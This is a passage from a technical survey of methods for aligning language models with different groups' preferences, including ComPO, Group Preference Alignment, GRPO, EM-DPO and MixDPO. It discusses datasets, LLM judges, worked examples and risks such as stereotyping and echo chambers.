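In a direct test, members of two groups would compare responses from both groups' models without knowing which model wrote each one. Suppose liberals prefer the liberal-trained model 60% of the time. If conservatives also prefer it 60% of the time, it is the better model for both groups, and training on conservatives' judgements has not helped them. If conservatives instead prefer their own model 60% of the time, each model fits its group. The test should also include a model trained on both groups' judgements, with the same total amount of data, because the usual alternative to separate models is one model for everyone.

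Small preferences take many comparisons to detect. If the members of a group truly prefer their own model 55% of the time, a study needs about 800 comparisons from that group to have an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. It needs more if a few people make most of the comparisons, since one person's choices tend to be similar.

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* is one of two public datasets that could supply the training pairs. It links every rating to a profile of the person who gave it and includes samples that match the census in the United Kingdom and the United States. It has 27,172 comparisons, so a group that made a tenth of them would have about 2,700. But each prompt has only one rater, so if a young person and an old one choose differently, the reason may be their ages or just the different questions they asked.

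Zhang and colleagues used their varied sampling method to collect Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 people in the same five countries as their survey. At least ten people judged responses to each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can check whether two members of a group choose the same response more often than a member and an outsider do. They can drop a grouping that fails this check before training any models.

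The dataset's participants are still an uneven sample of their countries. In India, 69% were men, and all participants, whatever their country, needed some English to follow the instructions. The researchers also provide a subset of 2,215 people balanced by age, gender and ethnicity, but could not balance it by education. A model trained on the Italian judgements would learn mostly from Italians who know English and do paid work online, so the people who judge it should include some Italians outside that group.

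## Studies of recorded behaviour: models trained on forum votes and chat logs

Few communities can pay people to rate responses, but forum members already vote on each other's comments, and people who use chatbots often thank them or complain. Records of these votes and messages can contain millions of judgements that people made for their own reasons. But nobody asked these people to compare two responses, so researchers have to infer which response a group prefers, and sometimes who belongs to the group.

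### Turning votes into pairs

Kumar and colleagues used an archive of Reddit threads collected in April 2023. Each prompt is a question posted to a subreddit, and the two responses are direct replies to it. Early replies tend to get more votes because they are visible for longer, so the researchers made a pair only if the later reply had at least twice as many votes as the earlier one.

Suppose a question on r/AskHistorians gets a reply at 9:00 that ends up with 40 votes, another at 10:00 with 100, and a third at 13:00 with 30. The 10:00 reply got more votes than the 9:00 reply despite being posted later, so the two form a pair with the 10:00 reply as the chosen response. The 13:00 reply forms no pairs, since it may have fewer votes only because it was posted last.

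The researchers took at most five pairs from each thread and dropped pairs in which one reply had more than five times as many sentences as the other. This left 1,371,271 training pairs from 187 subreddits, covering science, finance, history, politics, and gender and sexuality. More than half of the pairs concern gender and sexuality, and only 28,645 concern history. The researchers also removed replies containing web links, which suits r/AskHistorians badly because some of its best replies presumably link to their sources.

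The timing rule removes the advantage of posting early, but not every effect of visibility. Forums often show popular replies first, so a reply that takes the lead by luck can attract more votes. Members who vote may also have different tastes from those who only read. Reddit publishes totals instead of individual votes, so Kumar and colleagues had to treat each community as if its members agreed.

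### What the community's name adds

Kumar and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on each field with SFT and then DPO. Their method, ComPO, puts the subreddit's name before the question in both stages. To test it, they showed GPT-4 the subreddit's name, a question and two models' responses, and asked which response would get more upvotes there. The table gives win rates.

| Field | SFT with the name, against SFT without it | ComPO, against DPO without the name | ComPO given a wrong name, against ComPO given the right one |
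|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 49.6% | 56.7% | 47.8% |
| Science | 50.0% | 55.6% | 44.2% |
| History | 55.2% | 62.3% | 43.8% |
| Politics | 50.4% | 59.7% | 41.2% |
| Gender and sexuality | 52.2% | 55.0% | 46.1% |

Giving the model the subreddit's name made little difference under SFT, except in history. Under DPO it helped in every field, and using the name of a random subreddit from the same field made the responses worse. This fits how DPO learns from the contrast between two replies, since the name can help explain why one was preferred.

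Other results from the same test suggest that ComPO has a smaller advantage over plain DPO. In politics, ComPO beat the SFT model trained without names 59.9% of the time, and plain DPO beat that same model 58.2% of the time. If GPT-4's choices followed the Bradley–Terry model, these rates would imply that ComPO beats plain DPO only about 52% of the time, but it won 59.7% of their direct comparisons. The other fields show similar discrepancies. Perhaps a response's fit with the community affects GPT-4's choices more when the two responses are otherwise alike.

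The effect also appears modest on real votes. Kumar and colleagues trained reward models, with and without the subreddit's name, to predict which of two held-out comments had won. Including the name raised accuracy by 0.1 (science) to 1.2 (gender and sexuality) percentage points, to around 65% in each field. The gain may be small partly because the question often reveals the community anyway. ComPO's advantage was slightly smaller when a classifier could guess the subreddit from the question. By their regression, raising the classifier's probability for the right subreddit from 1% to 90% would lower a win rate of 58% to about 55%.

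The researchers also ran a human test on eight subreddits. They could not recruit enough members, so they looked for people who resembled members, such as women active on Reddit for r/AskWomen. Of the raters, 58% used the subreddit at least occasionally, and newcomers browsed it for five to ten minutes before starting. Three people judged which response to each of 239 questions would get more upvotes, giving 717 judgements. They chose ComPO's response 46.5% of the time and plain DPO's 37.1%, and called the rest ties.

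Excluding ties, raters preferred ComPO in 55.6% of judgements. Judgements on the same question are not independent, and roughly allowing for this gives a margin of error of about five points, so the result is barely distinguishable from an even split. Agreement between raters was moderate, with a Fleiss's κ of 0.36, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. This figure may be too high, because where a subreddit had more than three raters, the researchers kept the three who agreed most.

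ComPO did especially well on r/Conservative, where it won 50.6% to 27.6%. Results for the history subreddits were mixed, although GPT-4 had given ComPO its largest win there. Some of ComPO's overall advantage may come from writing less gibberish. For ComPO, 14.2% of responses were marked as gibberish by at least one rater, compared with 18.8% for plain DPO.

The ComPO experiment gives some evidence that community votes contain a usable signal. However, it tested a group-conditioned model and did not include a separate model for each subreddit, so it does not show whether a forum would do better with its own adapter.

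### From chat logs to opposing responses

A chat log normally contains one response to each message, so it has no pairs of responses. Mondal, Stokes and colleagues (2025), in *Group Preference Alignment*, used a language model to write the missing response. They worked with logs from Microsoft Copilot and WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT, and compared novice programmers with experts and users in the United States with users in China.

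The method first looks for differences between two groups. GPT-4o reads each user's next message, decides whether the user was satisfied, dissatisfied or neither, and infers why. The method sorts these reasons by group and by the kind of help the user wanted, such as debugging. GPT-4o then compares batches of reasons from the two groups, lists the differences, and rates each one from 1 to 5. Differences rated above a threshold go into a rubric for that kind of request. According to one rubric item for writing assistance, American users want detailed history with personal anecdotes, while Chinese users want straightforward summaries. If no difference passes the threshold, the rubric stays empty and the groups need no separate treatment.

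As a check, the researchers shuffled the novice and expert labels at random and extracted the rubrics again. The number of valid items fell sharply, often to zero. This suggests the original rubrics captured real differences between the two sets of conversations, although a language model also decided which items were valid.

The next step turns each logged response into a pair. Suppose a novice asks why Docker, a tool for packaging software, cannot read a settings file, and thanks the chatbot for a step-by-step explanation. That explanation becomes the chosen response. A language model then writes a rejected response that follows the experts' rubric, perhaps a terse reply that only names the faulty line. If the novice had complained instead, the logged explanation would become the rejected response, and the language model would write a chosen one that follows the novices' rubric. Training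 with DPO on these pairs produces one model for novices and another for experts.

These pairs differ mainly in what separates the groups, which should make them informative. But no novice judged the added responses, and many novices might have been happy with the terse fix. The logged and added responses can also come from different language models, so if most of the logged responses had satisfied their users, DPO could partly learn to imitate the model that wrote them.

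The group labels are also uncertain. A GPT-4o classifier inferred users' expertise from each conversation, and one researcher agreed closely with its labels on about 100 examples (κ = 0.88). This agreement supports the classifier's labels for the conversations, but they may not reflect a user's overall expertise, since an expert in one programming language may sound like a novice when asking about another. The country labels came from users' locations, which do not establish nationality or culture.

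With Llama 3 8B as the base model and GPT-4o as the judge, the novices' model beat the untrained model 71.3% to 25.9%, and the experts' model won 53.2% to 40.6%. Mondal and colleagues take the smaller margin for experts to mean that ordinary models already suit them. But the Copilot data contained 5,800 novice conversations and only 2,200 expert ones, so the experts' model also had less training data.

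Part of the improvement was general rather than specific to the groups. On ArenaHard, where the judge did not play a group member, all four models (for novices, experts, Americans and Chinese users) beat the untrained model, with wins exceeding losses by 3.8 to 10.2 points. A clearer test of group fit would be to give novices' questions to both the novices' and the experts' models, but Mondal and colleagues do not report this comparison.

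One study compared DPO with KTO, which can use chat logs directly because it doesn't need paired responses. KTO trained on the logged responses alone beat the untrained model in 53.4% of comparisons. Adding opposing responses raised this to 67.6%, and DPO reached 73.4%. DPO also beat KTO in 70.6% of comparisons when KTO had only the logged responses, and in 61.5% when it had both. Writing opposing responses therefore seems to have helped more than the choice of loss.

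### Fine-tuning or prompting

A developer can also put the rubric in the prompt instead of training the model. Mondal and colleagues tried both approaches with the same rubrics. The table shows how often GPT-4o preferred the fine-tuned Llama model and how often it preferred the untrained model with the rubric in its prompt. The remaining judgements were ties, except in the Copilot experts' row, where the published figures do not add up to 100%. The WildChat programming rows include only judgements for which GPT-4o rated its confidence at least 75 out of 100.

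| Group | Conversations | Fine-tuned model preferred | Rubric prompt preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| American users, writing (WildChat) | 8,000 | 85.5% | 14.0% |
| Expert programmers (WildChat) | 6,000 | 56.2% | 43.8% |
| Novice programmers (Copilot) | 5,800 | 63.1% | 36.6% |
| Expert programmers (Copilot) | 2,200 | 53.1% | 38.4% |
| Novice programmers (WildChat) | 2,000 | 44.2% | 55.8% |
| Chinese users, writing (WildChat) | 800 | 39.4% | 40.8% |

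Fine-tuning won for every group with more than 2,000 conversations. Prompting won for the WildChat novices and was about level for Chinese users. That threshold might differ for other groups, since these six differ in more than size. For Copilot's experts, fine-tuning won the direct comparison, although Mondal and colleagues describe prompting as the better method because it had a higher win rate against the untrained model (57.1%, compared with 53.2% for fine-tuning). Fine-tuning beat prompting by a wider margin when they used Gemma 2 9B instead of Llama (69.0% to 31.0%).

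The model for Chinese users also lost to simpler prompts. An instruction to write for a Chinese user beat it 40.8% to 35.2%, and a prompt that had the untrained model first list what such a user would expect beat it 54.9% to 28.2%. The rubric prompt beat both, so the rubrics were useful even though 800 conversations were apparently too few for training. In a separate test on WildChat programmers, the benefit of rubric prompts levelled off at about 1,000 conversations.

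For American writers, adding the rubric to the prompt made the responses slightly worse than giving no instructions, with 45.5% wins and 53.5% losses.

*CommunityBench* trained Qwen2.5 7B on community preferences from Reddit, using SFT rather than DPO, and tested how well it predicted individuals' survey answers. The trained model did better than the same kind of model given only a description of the person in its prompt. It also did better than a model prompted with past statements by people with the same demographic traits on most of the ten topics, but not on social inequality. Combining training with quoted statements did not reliably improve on using just one of them.

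In the same work, models predicted a community's preferences best when the prompt included its actual conversations, less well with a summary, and worst with only basic information about the subreddit. A one-line instruction to write for a certain group is therefore a poor test of how well prompting can work. A small community could try a prompt with a dozen of its best replies before collecting preference pairs for DPO.

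### Learning from what a community accepts

Some communities have no votes that yield clear preference pairs, and asking members to rate responses could harm them. *Density-Guided Response Optimization* (Gerard and Volkova, 2026) proposes a method for such cases and applies it to support groups for people with eating disorders. The method assumes that the responses a community accepts resemble one another, so a candidate response close to many of them is probably acceptable.

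An encoder first turns each text into a vector. For a new question, the method finds the 150 most similar past contexts and takes the replies they received. It then scores a candidate by the average of

exp(−d² / 2σ²)

over those replies, where d is the distance between the candidate's vector and a reply's, and σ (here a width, not the sigmoid function) sets how quickly closeness fades. Suppose that σ is 1 and there are only three past replies. A candidate at distances of 0.5, 0.5 and 1 scores 0.79, and one at distances of 1.5, 2 and 2 scores 0.20. The first becomes the chosen response and the second the rejected one, and ordinary DPO trains on the pair. The method thus still uses pairs, but no person has labelled them.

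Gerard and Volkova checked the scores against votes in seven subreddits. The higher-scoring reply was the more popular one in 57% to 72% of pairs, while a reward model trained on human preferences picked the more popular reply in 65% to 80%. The score did almost as well as the reward model on r/AskHistorians (72% against 74%), but much worse on r/AskCulinary (57% against 72%). Only 164 test pairs came from r/AskHistorians, so each of its figures is uncertain by about seven points. That forum may also be a favourable case, since its strict rules make acceptable replies more alike.

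The past replies in this check included both popular and unpopular ones, so the score measured how typical a reply was, which is not quite the same as how well members liked it. An excellent but unusual reply would score badly.

Gerard and Volkova then tested the method on eating disorder communities on Reddit, Twitter and specialist forums, and on Russian-language groups documenting a conflict on the social network VKontakte. Three language models, used as judges, preferred the method's responses to the untrained model's in 72% to 81% of comparisons, but preferred them to those of a model trained by SFT on community text in only 54% to 58%. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from imitating the community, with DPO adding a little more. Domain experts also judged 200 examples, and Gerard and Volkova report that the experts' preferences correlated strongly with the language models'.

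### Language models that play group members

In all three studies, the largest tests used language models to predict what a group would like. Kumar and colleagues used GPT-4 to predict upvotes. Mondal and colleagues prompted GPT-4o to act as, for example, a novice programmer and choose the response it would prefer in that role. They took this approach from *Can LLM be a Personalized Judge?* (2024) by Yijiang River Dong, Tiancheng Hu and Nigel Collier. Kumar and colleagues cite the same paper when they say such judges are biased.

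In the ComPO experiment, GPT-4's judgments matched those of the majority of human raters 69.8% of the time. GPT-4 is therefore useful for spotting large differences between models, but a win rate of 55% could easily reflect its own biases. Most of the raters were not regular members of the community, so agreement with them is only indirect evidence that GPT-4's judgments match the community's preferences.

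*CommunityBench*, which covers 6,919 communities, gives further reason for caution. In one of its tasks, a model must pick which of about four responses a given community upvoted most. GPT-4o was right 38.6% of the time and the best of 17 models 40.3%, compared with about 25% for random guessing, even though the researchers had chosen responses that differed in popularity. Yet GPT-4o was right 84.3% of the time when it was shown how a community had voted and had to identify that community from several candidates. A model can evidently recognise a community without being able to predict reliably which comment its members will upvote most. Models also did worse on subreddits with fewer subscribers, which are the communities least able to recruit human judges. Newer models than those tested may do better.

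The problem is more serious in Mondal and colleagues' experiments because GPT-4o classified users as satisfied or not, wrote the rubrics and then judged the results in the role of a group member. If GPT-4o wrongly associated Chinese users with a preference for brevity, that error could enter the rubric, the training pairs and the final score without any Chinese user having a chance to disagree.

Mondal and colleagues also had the judge rate its confidence, and published separate results for judgements rated 75 or more, which changed some conclusions. Among American writers, the rubric prompt lost to the untrained model over all judgements but won 54.1% to 45.9% over the confident ones. High confidence may indicate a more reliable judgement, or just a response that fits the judge's stereotype more closely.

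Another of their tests used responses that real users had complained about. Given the complaint, GPT-4o picked whichever of two new responses differed more from the original in a way that would avoid the complaint. The rubric prompt beat the untrained model 69.6% to 29.4%. Using real complaints improves on pure role-play, but a response that avoids one complaint can still provoke another.

### Echo chambers and stereotypes

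Kumar and colleagues warn that a model trained with their own method, on what a community rewards, may give that community's members little except what they already believe. They add that such models could learn the community's stereotypes, narrow the range of views its members see and alienate those who disagree with the majority.

Training on votes could make a model more one-sided than the forum. A visitor to the forum can read both the most popular reply and the second most popular, but after preference collapse a model may hardly ever express the second view. The method based on typical replies has a similar bias, because a dissenting reply is usually far from the others and so tends to become the rejected response.

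The consequences of training a model on a community's behaviour depend on what the community accepts. Learning r/AskHistorians' preference for citations seems harmless, but a model trained on an eating disorder forum might learn to give dangerous advice that members accept. Gerard and Volkova acknowledge that their method reproduces harmful norms and misinformation, and that people could manipulate the model by coordinating their votes or posts.

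Stereotyping is a particular risk when groups are defined by country. The rubrics that Mondal and colleagues extracted often refer to American users as "Western" and Chinese users as "Eastern". One item describes Eastern users as valuing clarity, conciseness and brevity. A tendency inferred from 800 conversations thus becomes a rule for anyone in China, or even in Asia. The researchers recognise that groups overlap and preferences change, but do not discuss stereotyping. However, the rubrics are in plain language, so a developer can read them and delete a bad rule, which is much harder to do with an adapter's weights.

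A model that hasn't been adapted to a community isn't neutral either. Kumar and colleagues cite earlier findings that language models lean liberal and reflect men's voices more than women's. In their human test, r/Conservative and r/AskWomen were among the subreddits where ComPO helped most. Adapting the model to these communities may correct an existing bias, but it may also create a new one.

Kumar and colleagues suggest combining community training with methods that present several points of view, giving users controls they can understand, and considering the individual as well as the community. They also want developers to explain how the personalisation works. Gerard and Volkova recommend consulting the people affected before using a model in a sensitive community, letting members give feedback and opt out where feasible, and monitoring the model as norms change. Without community consent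 and proper oversight, they would treat their method as "an analytical instrument rather than a deployment-ready alignment strategy".

Neither team tested these safeguards or measured whether its models narrowed what people read. A researcher could start by counting how often responses to contested questions mention the main opposing argument, before and after training. Some safeguards also conflict with the purpose of the method. For example, filtering dangerous advice out of an eating disorder forum's data means overruling what the community accepted. That is probably right when members' health is at stake, but much harder to justify for a political forum whose views the developer dislikes.

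## Method trials: training for several groups at once

A developer with data from several groups can pool it, which favours the majority, or train a separate model for each group, which leaves small groups with few preference pairs to train on. Researchers have proposed several methods to avoid both problems. The choice between them depends largely on whether the developer knows each rater's group, knows only which judgements came from the same person, or knows neither.

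### Known groups: more weight for the worst served

Ordinary DPO minimises the average loss over all pairs, so a group that supplied 5% of the pairs has about 5% of the influence. Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, instead minimise the loss of whichever group has the highest one:

max over groups g of L_DPO(π, D_g),

where D_g is the set of pairs from group g. The prompt includes the group's name, as in ComPO. Training with Group Robust Preference Optimisation goes as follows:

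1. Give every group the same weight.
2. Draw a pair at random from the whole dataset and compute its DPO loss.
3. Multiply the weight of that pair's group by exp(η × loss × N/N_g), where η is a step size, N is the total number of pairs and N_g is the number from that group. Then rescale the weights to sum to one.
4. Update the policy on the pair, with the gradient multiplied by the group's new weight and by N/N_g.
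5. Return to step 2.

The factor N/N_g corrects for small groups being drawn less often. Suppose group A has 800 pairs and group B has 200, both weights are 0.5, and η is 0.1. The table shows one step for each possible draw, with made-up losses.

| Pair drawn from | Loss | Multiplier for the group's weight | New weights of A and B | Gradient multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.3 | exp(0.1 × 0.3 × 1.25) = 1.04 | 0.51 and 0.49 | 1.25 × 0.51 = 0.64 |
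| B | 0.9 | exp(0.1 × 0.9 × 5) = 1.57 | 0.39 and 0.61 | 5 × 0.61 = 3.1 |

Over five typical draws, four from A and one from B, B's weight rises to about 0.57. If the losses stayed the same, it would be about 0.95 after 50 draws. In practice, the extra training should lower B's loss, and the weights stop shifting once the two losses are equal.

Because the prompt names the group, a flexible enough model with unlimited data could learn each group's ideal policy whatever the weights. Ramesh and colleagues prove the related result that applying the worst-group rule to the reinforcement learning objective, instead of to the loss on preference pairs, leaves the ideal policy unchanged. The weights matter only because groups share parameters, data and training time.

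The researchers first tested Group Robust Preference Optimisation on artificial data with two groups, eight possible responses and 300 preferences. They compared it with plain DPO and with a simpler correction that weights each pair by the inverse of its group's size. When the groups differed only in size, the simpler correction performed almost as well as the full method. When the groups were equal in size but one was harder to learn, the simpler correction had no effect, and the full method had a lower worst-group loss. The full method had the clearest advantage when the groups differed in both size and difficulty.

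A second test used GlobalOpinionQA, a collection of survey questions with the percentage of people in each country who chose each answer. Ramesh and colleagues trained Gemma 2B, a small Google model, on 309 to 712 questions from each of Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan. They marked a country's most popular answer as chosen and another answer, picked at random, as rejected, and used the IPO loss instead of the DPO loss. Over five runs, the robust version had a lower worst-group loss than plain IPO, ranked more pairs correctly for the worst-served country, and narrowed the gap between countries.

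The weights of the second and fifth groups increased during training. If the groups are numbered in the order the paper lists the countries, these are Egypt and Japan, and Japan had the most data of the five. In that case, weighting by size would have reduced the influence of a country that needed more.

A high loss can also mean that a group's members disagree. If 62% of a group prefer one response, no model can bring the average DPO loss on their votes below 0.66. For a group that splits 90 to 10, the minimum is 0.33. The method would therefore keep shifting weight to the more divided group even after the model had learned all it could from that group's votes.

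Ramesh and colleagues acknowledge that methods of this type often help the worst-served group at the expense of the average or of the best-served group. They suggest a compromise loss:

(1 − χ) × average loss + χ × worst-group loss.

When χ is 0.5 and the average counts two groups equally, each group gets at least a quarter of the weight. The paper leaves the choice of χ to future work and adds that the method has little advantage when groups are similar in size and difficulty.

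### The reward-model counterpart

*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) applies a worst-group rule to RLHF. It fits one reward model for each subpopulation, then uses reinforcement learning to train a single policy that maximises the lowest expected reward across the groups. It compares groups by the reward they get from what the model writes, whereas Group Robust Preference Optimisation compares them by how badly the model predicts their choices.

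In a small test by Chakraborty and colleagues, the majority preferred positive sentiment and the minority preferred conciseness, and the trained model wrote text that was both positive and short. This disagreement is easy to resolve because one response can satisfy both groups. That would be impossible if, for example, one group wanted an answer about Rome to cite a historian for every claim and the other wanted no citations. The researchers also ran larger experiments.

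The method has the drawbacks of RLHF described earlier and also requires an additional reward model for each group. But it lets the developer score new responses for each group during training, whereas Group Robust Preference Optimisation learns only from the pairs in the dataset.

### Unknown groups: guessing each rater's type

Many datasets record which judgements came from the same person but nothing else about that person. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, infer the groups from the judgements. Their method, EM-DPO, adapts expectation–maximisation (EM), a standard statistical technique for data that mix several hidden types.

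The developer chooses a number of types, K, and makes K copies of the SFT model, one for each type. Training then alternates between two steps. The first step estimates the probability that each rater belongs to each type. Each model assigns a probability to every choice the rater made. The product of these probabilities, multiplied by the type's estimated share of the population, is the rater's score for that type. Dividing each score by the sum of the rater's scores gives the probability of each type. The second step uses DPO to train every model on all the pairs, weighting each rater's pairs by the probability that the rater is of that model's type. It also updates each type's estimated share to the average probability of that type across raters.

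Suppose a rater has made three choices. Model 1 gives them probabilities of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, which multiply to 0.336, and model 2 gives them 0.4, 0.5 and 0.3, which multiply to 0.06. If the types are equally common, the probability that the rater is of type 1 is 0.336/(0.336 + 0.06) = 85%. The rater's pairs then get a weight of 0.85 in training model 1 and 0.15 in training model 2. Based on the first choice alone, the probability would be 67%.

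If every copy of the model started out identical, each rater would always be equally likely to belong to any group, so the method needs a starting guess. Chidambaram and colleagues get one from K-means, a simple clustering algorithm. They warn that expectation-maximisation (EM) is sensitive to its starting point and can settle on a poor solution.

One trial of EM-DPO used simulated people from four countries in GlobalOpinionQA. Each of the 1,500 training users answered 32 questions, with answers drawn from their country's distribution, which gave 48,000 pairs. The table shows the percentage of test pairs that the best model for each country ranked correctly.

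| Country and share of users | Plain DPO | K-means, then DPO | EM-DPO | DPO with known countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, 15% | 68.1% | 70.2% | 71.0% | 70.3% |
| Indonesia, 20% | 73.2% | 71.8% | 71.5% | 74.0% |
| Mexico, 30% | 75.4% | 74.7% | 74.7% | 73.8% |
| Pakistan, 35% | 75.4% | 76.5% | 76.7% | 77.9% |

EM-DPO raised the score for Britain, the smallest group, by 2.9 points and lowered Indonesia's by 1.7. K-means did almost as well. Even when every user's country was known, the average was only about one point higher than with plain DPO, so clustering could add little. This may be partly because the simulated users often gave answers unusual for their country, which no country-level model can predict.

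### Why three options can reveal what two cannot

Chidambaram and colleagues also ask whether judgements contain enough information to recover the types. They assume that a response's reward is a weighted sum of its features, such as relevance and style, and that the weights differ between people. If each person makes only one choice between two responses, even data from infinitely many people cannot determine how the weights are distributed.

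The proof uses a population in which half the people have one set of weights and the other half have the opposite weights. If the first half choose one response over another with probability 0.73, the second half do so with probability 0.27, and the average is 0.5. The same cancellation happens for every pair of responses. The population therefore produces the same data as one in which everybody is indifferent, or one in which the two halves hold much stronger opposing views.

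Adding a third option makes it possible to distinguish divided readers from indifferent ones. Suppose half of a forum's readers give a footnoted reply about Rome a score of 1, a compromise 0 and a lively reply −1, and the other half give the reverse. The Bradley–Terry model extends to three options by making each one's probability proportional to exp(score). The first half then choose the three replies 67%, 24% and 9% of the time, and the second half 9%, 24% and 67%. Together they choose the compromise 24% of the time, whereas indifferent readers would choose it 33% of the time. The more divided the readers are, the less often they choose the compromise; if the scores were 2, 0 and −2, they would choose it only 12% of the time.

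The general result comes from a 2012 econometrics paper by Jeremy Fox and colleagues. If each person chooses once from at least three options, picking only their favourite, those choices are enough to recover the distribution of weights, given infinitely many people. The features must vary enough, people's tastes must be unrelated to the responses they see, and extreme tastes must not be too common.

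Chidambaram and colleagues' conclusion that binary comparisons are "fundamentally insufficient" for learning diverse preferences is too strong for datasets in which each person makes many choices. Their own work shows that enough varied comparisons reveal an individual's weights, though the number needed grows with the number of features. Far fewer are enough to tell simple cases apart. If every reader in the divided forum compared a footnoted reply with a compromise on two different questions, 61% would choose the same kind of reply both times (0.73² + 0.27²). Only 50% of indifferent readers would do so, so recording who made each choice helps even with two choices per reader.

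A test of the theory used simulated personalities that chose between short phrases, such as "act wild and crazy". Two personalities were exact opposites, and each simulated user made one choice. The table gives the percentage of test pairs ranked correctly.

| Personality and share of users | Plain DPO | EM-DPO, two options | EM-DPO, three options | DPO with known types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1, 30% | 53.2% | 51.5% | 58.4% | 76.0% |
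| P2, the opposite of P1, 30% | 51.2% | 55.0% | 58.4% | 77.3% |
| P3, 40% | 66.6% | 65.1% | 63.4% | 71.0% |

Offering three responses instead of two improved results for the two opposed personalities, as the theory predicts, but the models remained about 18 points behind those trained with known types. The largest group did best with plain DPO, although the paper describes the three-option version as the best on accuracy. A choice among three responses also carries more information than a choice between two, which may account for part of the gain.

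### Combining the models by min–max regret

EM-DPO produces K models, but an operator may not know which type a new user belongs to. Chidambaram and colleagues therefore train one more policy to serve all the types. A type's regret is the reward it gets from its own best policy minus the reward it gets from the shared one, and they try to minimise the largest regret across types.

Preference data leave a constant in each group's rewards unknown, which makes rewards difficult to compare between groups. Regret avoids this problem because the constant cancels. Suppose group A's reward is 2.20 higher for y1 than for y2, group B's is 1.39 higher for y2 than for y1, and each group's less preferred response has a reward of zero. Ignoring the KL penalty, a policy that maximises the lower of the two expected rewards produces y1 39% of the time. If both of B's rewards were 3 higher, B would always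 appear better off than A, and the policy would produce y1 every time. Minimising the larger of the two groups' regrets gives y1 61% of the time in both cases. A developer who uses *MaxMin-RLHF* has to put the reward models on a common scale first.

Regret is also a more sensible measure than raw loss for a group whose members disagree. Such a group has a high loss even under its own best model, but its regret under that model is zero.

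Minimising regret exactly would require generating text throughout training while keeping all K models in memory. Chidambaram and colleagues use a less computationally demanding approximation. They start with equal weights on the types, train the shared policy for a few batches of DPO with each rater's pairs weighted by the rater's probable types, and measure each type's regret. They then raise the weights of types with high regret and repeat.

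The table gives the largest regret of any inferred type, where lower is better.

| Policy | GlobalOpinionQA | Personality phrases |
|---|---|---|
| Min–max regret | 1.73 | 3.44 |
| Plain DPO | 3.18 | 4.14 |
| One of the K models, picked at random | 3.54 | 6.26 |

The largest regret is 46% lower than with plain DPO on the survey questions, but only 17% lower on the personality phrases. These figures are calculated from the EM-DPO models' own implicit rewards, so they depend on EM-DPO having identified the types and their preferences correctly. That is doubtful for the personalities, whose models ranked around 60% of pairs correctly.

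### Keeping a group's disagreement in one model

The methods above give each group or type a single set of preferences. Binwei Yao and colleagues wanted one group's model to express the range of its members' opinions, and proposed Group Distributional Preference Optimisation in *No Preference Left Behind*. Their model first writes a belief, such as how far it agrees with a statement, and then a response that expresses it. Training uses two losses:

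- A calibration loss compares the probabilities the model gives to the possible beliefs with the shares of the group that hold them. It combines a KL divergence with ordinary imitation of the belief text.
- A preference loss applies DPO after adding a belief to the prompt. The chosen response expresses that belief and the rejected response expresses another.

Suppose 62% of a group think imported goods are good for their country and 38% disagree. In ordinary DPO, the two sides' preference pairs contradict each other, and the model can learn to express the majority view at the expense of the minority's. When the prompt includes a belief, a response in favour of imports is chosen after "agree" and rejected after "disagree", so the pairs no longer conflict. The calibration loss separately trains the model to write "agree" 62% of the time. Lowering β no longer makes the minority view disappear,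 because β does not change how often the model writes each belief.

Yao and colleagues built dialogues from GlobalOpinionQA for the United States, Pakistan and South Africa. GPT-3.5 rephrased the questions and wrote a response for each answer. The frequency of each chosen belief followed the country's survey results. The smaller training sets had 4,960 to 14,321 examples per country, and the larger ones had 54,896 to 176,905. A second task used Amazon film reviews, with the star rating as the belief and the review as the response.

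Yao and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large and Pythia 2.8B, two small older models, and compared Group Distributional Preference Optimisation with SFT, DPO, prompts containing a few examples, and models fine-tuned to learn from such examples. The model's beliefs moved further from the group's during DPO training, but closer to them during training with the new method. They also report that models trained with their method were better than the alternatives at matching a group's distribution and at writing responses that fit the stated belief.

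The method needs a list of possible beliefs and an estimate of how many people hold each. Surveys and star ratings supply both, but there is no such list for a forum's preference for citations or a lively tone. Users may also dislike getting a randomly drawn opinion. An operator could instead let users pick the belief, which ordinary DPO does not allow.

### Learning how much preferences vary in strength

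Imai, Heydari and colleagues (2026), in *MixDPO*, require no information about raters. Their method, from January 2026, has no connection with the MixDPO that Pang and colleagues proposed a month later for near-ties. It replaces DPO's fixed β with a range of values, on the view that some people distinguish between two responses more sharply than others. For one pair, the loss is

−log E_β[σ(βΔ)],

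where Δ is the chosen response's log [π_θ / π_ref] minus the rejected response's, and E_β is the average over a distribution of β that the model learns during training. Imai and colleagues tried two families of distribution, log-normal and gamma.

Suppose β is either 0.02 or 0.18, with equal probability, instead of always 0.1. In result A of the earlier worked example, where Δ is 10, the loss rises only slightly, from 0.31 to 0.35. For a pair that the model ranks badly wrong, with Δ at −50, the loss falls from 5.0 to 2.0, and the pair pushes the model only about a seventh as hard. This is useful protection if the pair is a rater's mistake, but it reduces a minority's influence if the pair records their real preference.

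The method can't represent opposite preferences, because β is always positive. Imai and colleagues state that it models how strongly people respond to a shared idea of quality, not disagreement about what quality is. It therefore can't model Democrats and Republicans who want opposite answers.

They trained two small models on PRISM, the English part of Community Alignment, and HH-RLHF. The table shows how often GPT-4 Turbo preferred the trained model's responses to those of an SFT model trained on the same data.

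| Model and dataset | DPO | MixDPO, log-normal | MixDPO, gamma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 2.8B, PRISM | 51.1% | 59.6% | 62.3% |
| Pythia 2.8B, Community Alignment | 35.9% | 41.2% | 47.6% |
| Pythia 2.8B, HH-RLHF | 69.3% | 71.7% | 58.2% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, PRISM | 65.0% | 67.6% | 67.9% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, Community Alignment | 70.7% | 70.8% | 67.5% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, HH-RLHF | 71.6% | 73.8% | 54.9% |

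The log-normal version of MixDPO was never worse than DPO, but only its gain on PRISM with Pythia was statistically significant. The gamma version had the largest gain, 11.2 points, but also significant losses of 11 and 17 points on HH-RLHF. DPO's β stayed at 0.1 throughout, whereas MixDPO could change both the average β and its spread. Part of the gain may therefore come from a better setting of β, which a developer could find for ordinary DPO by trying several values.

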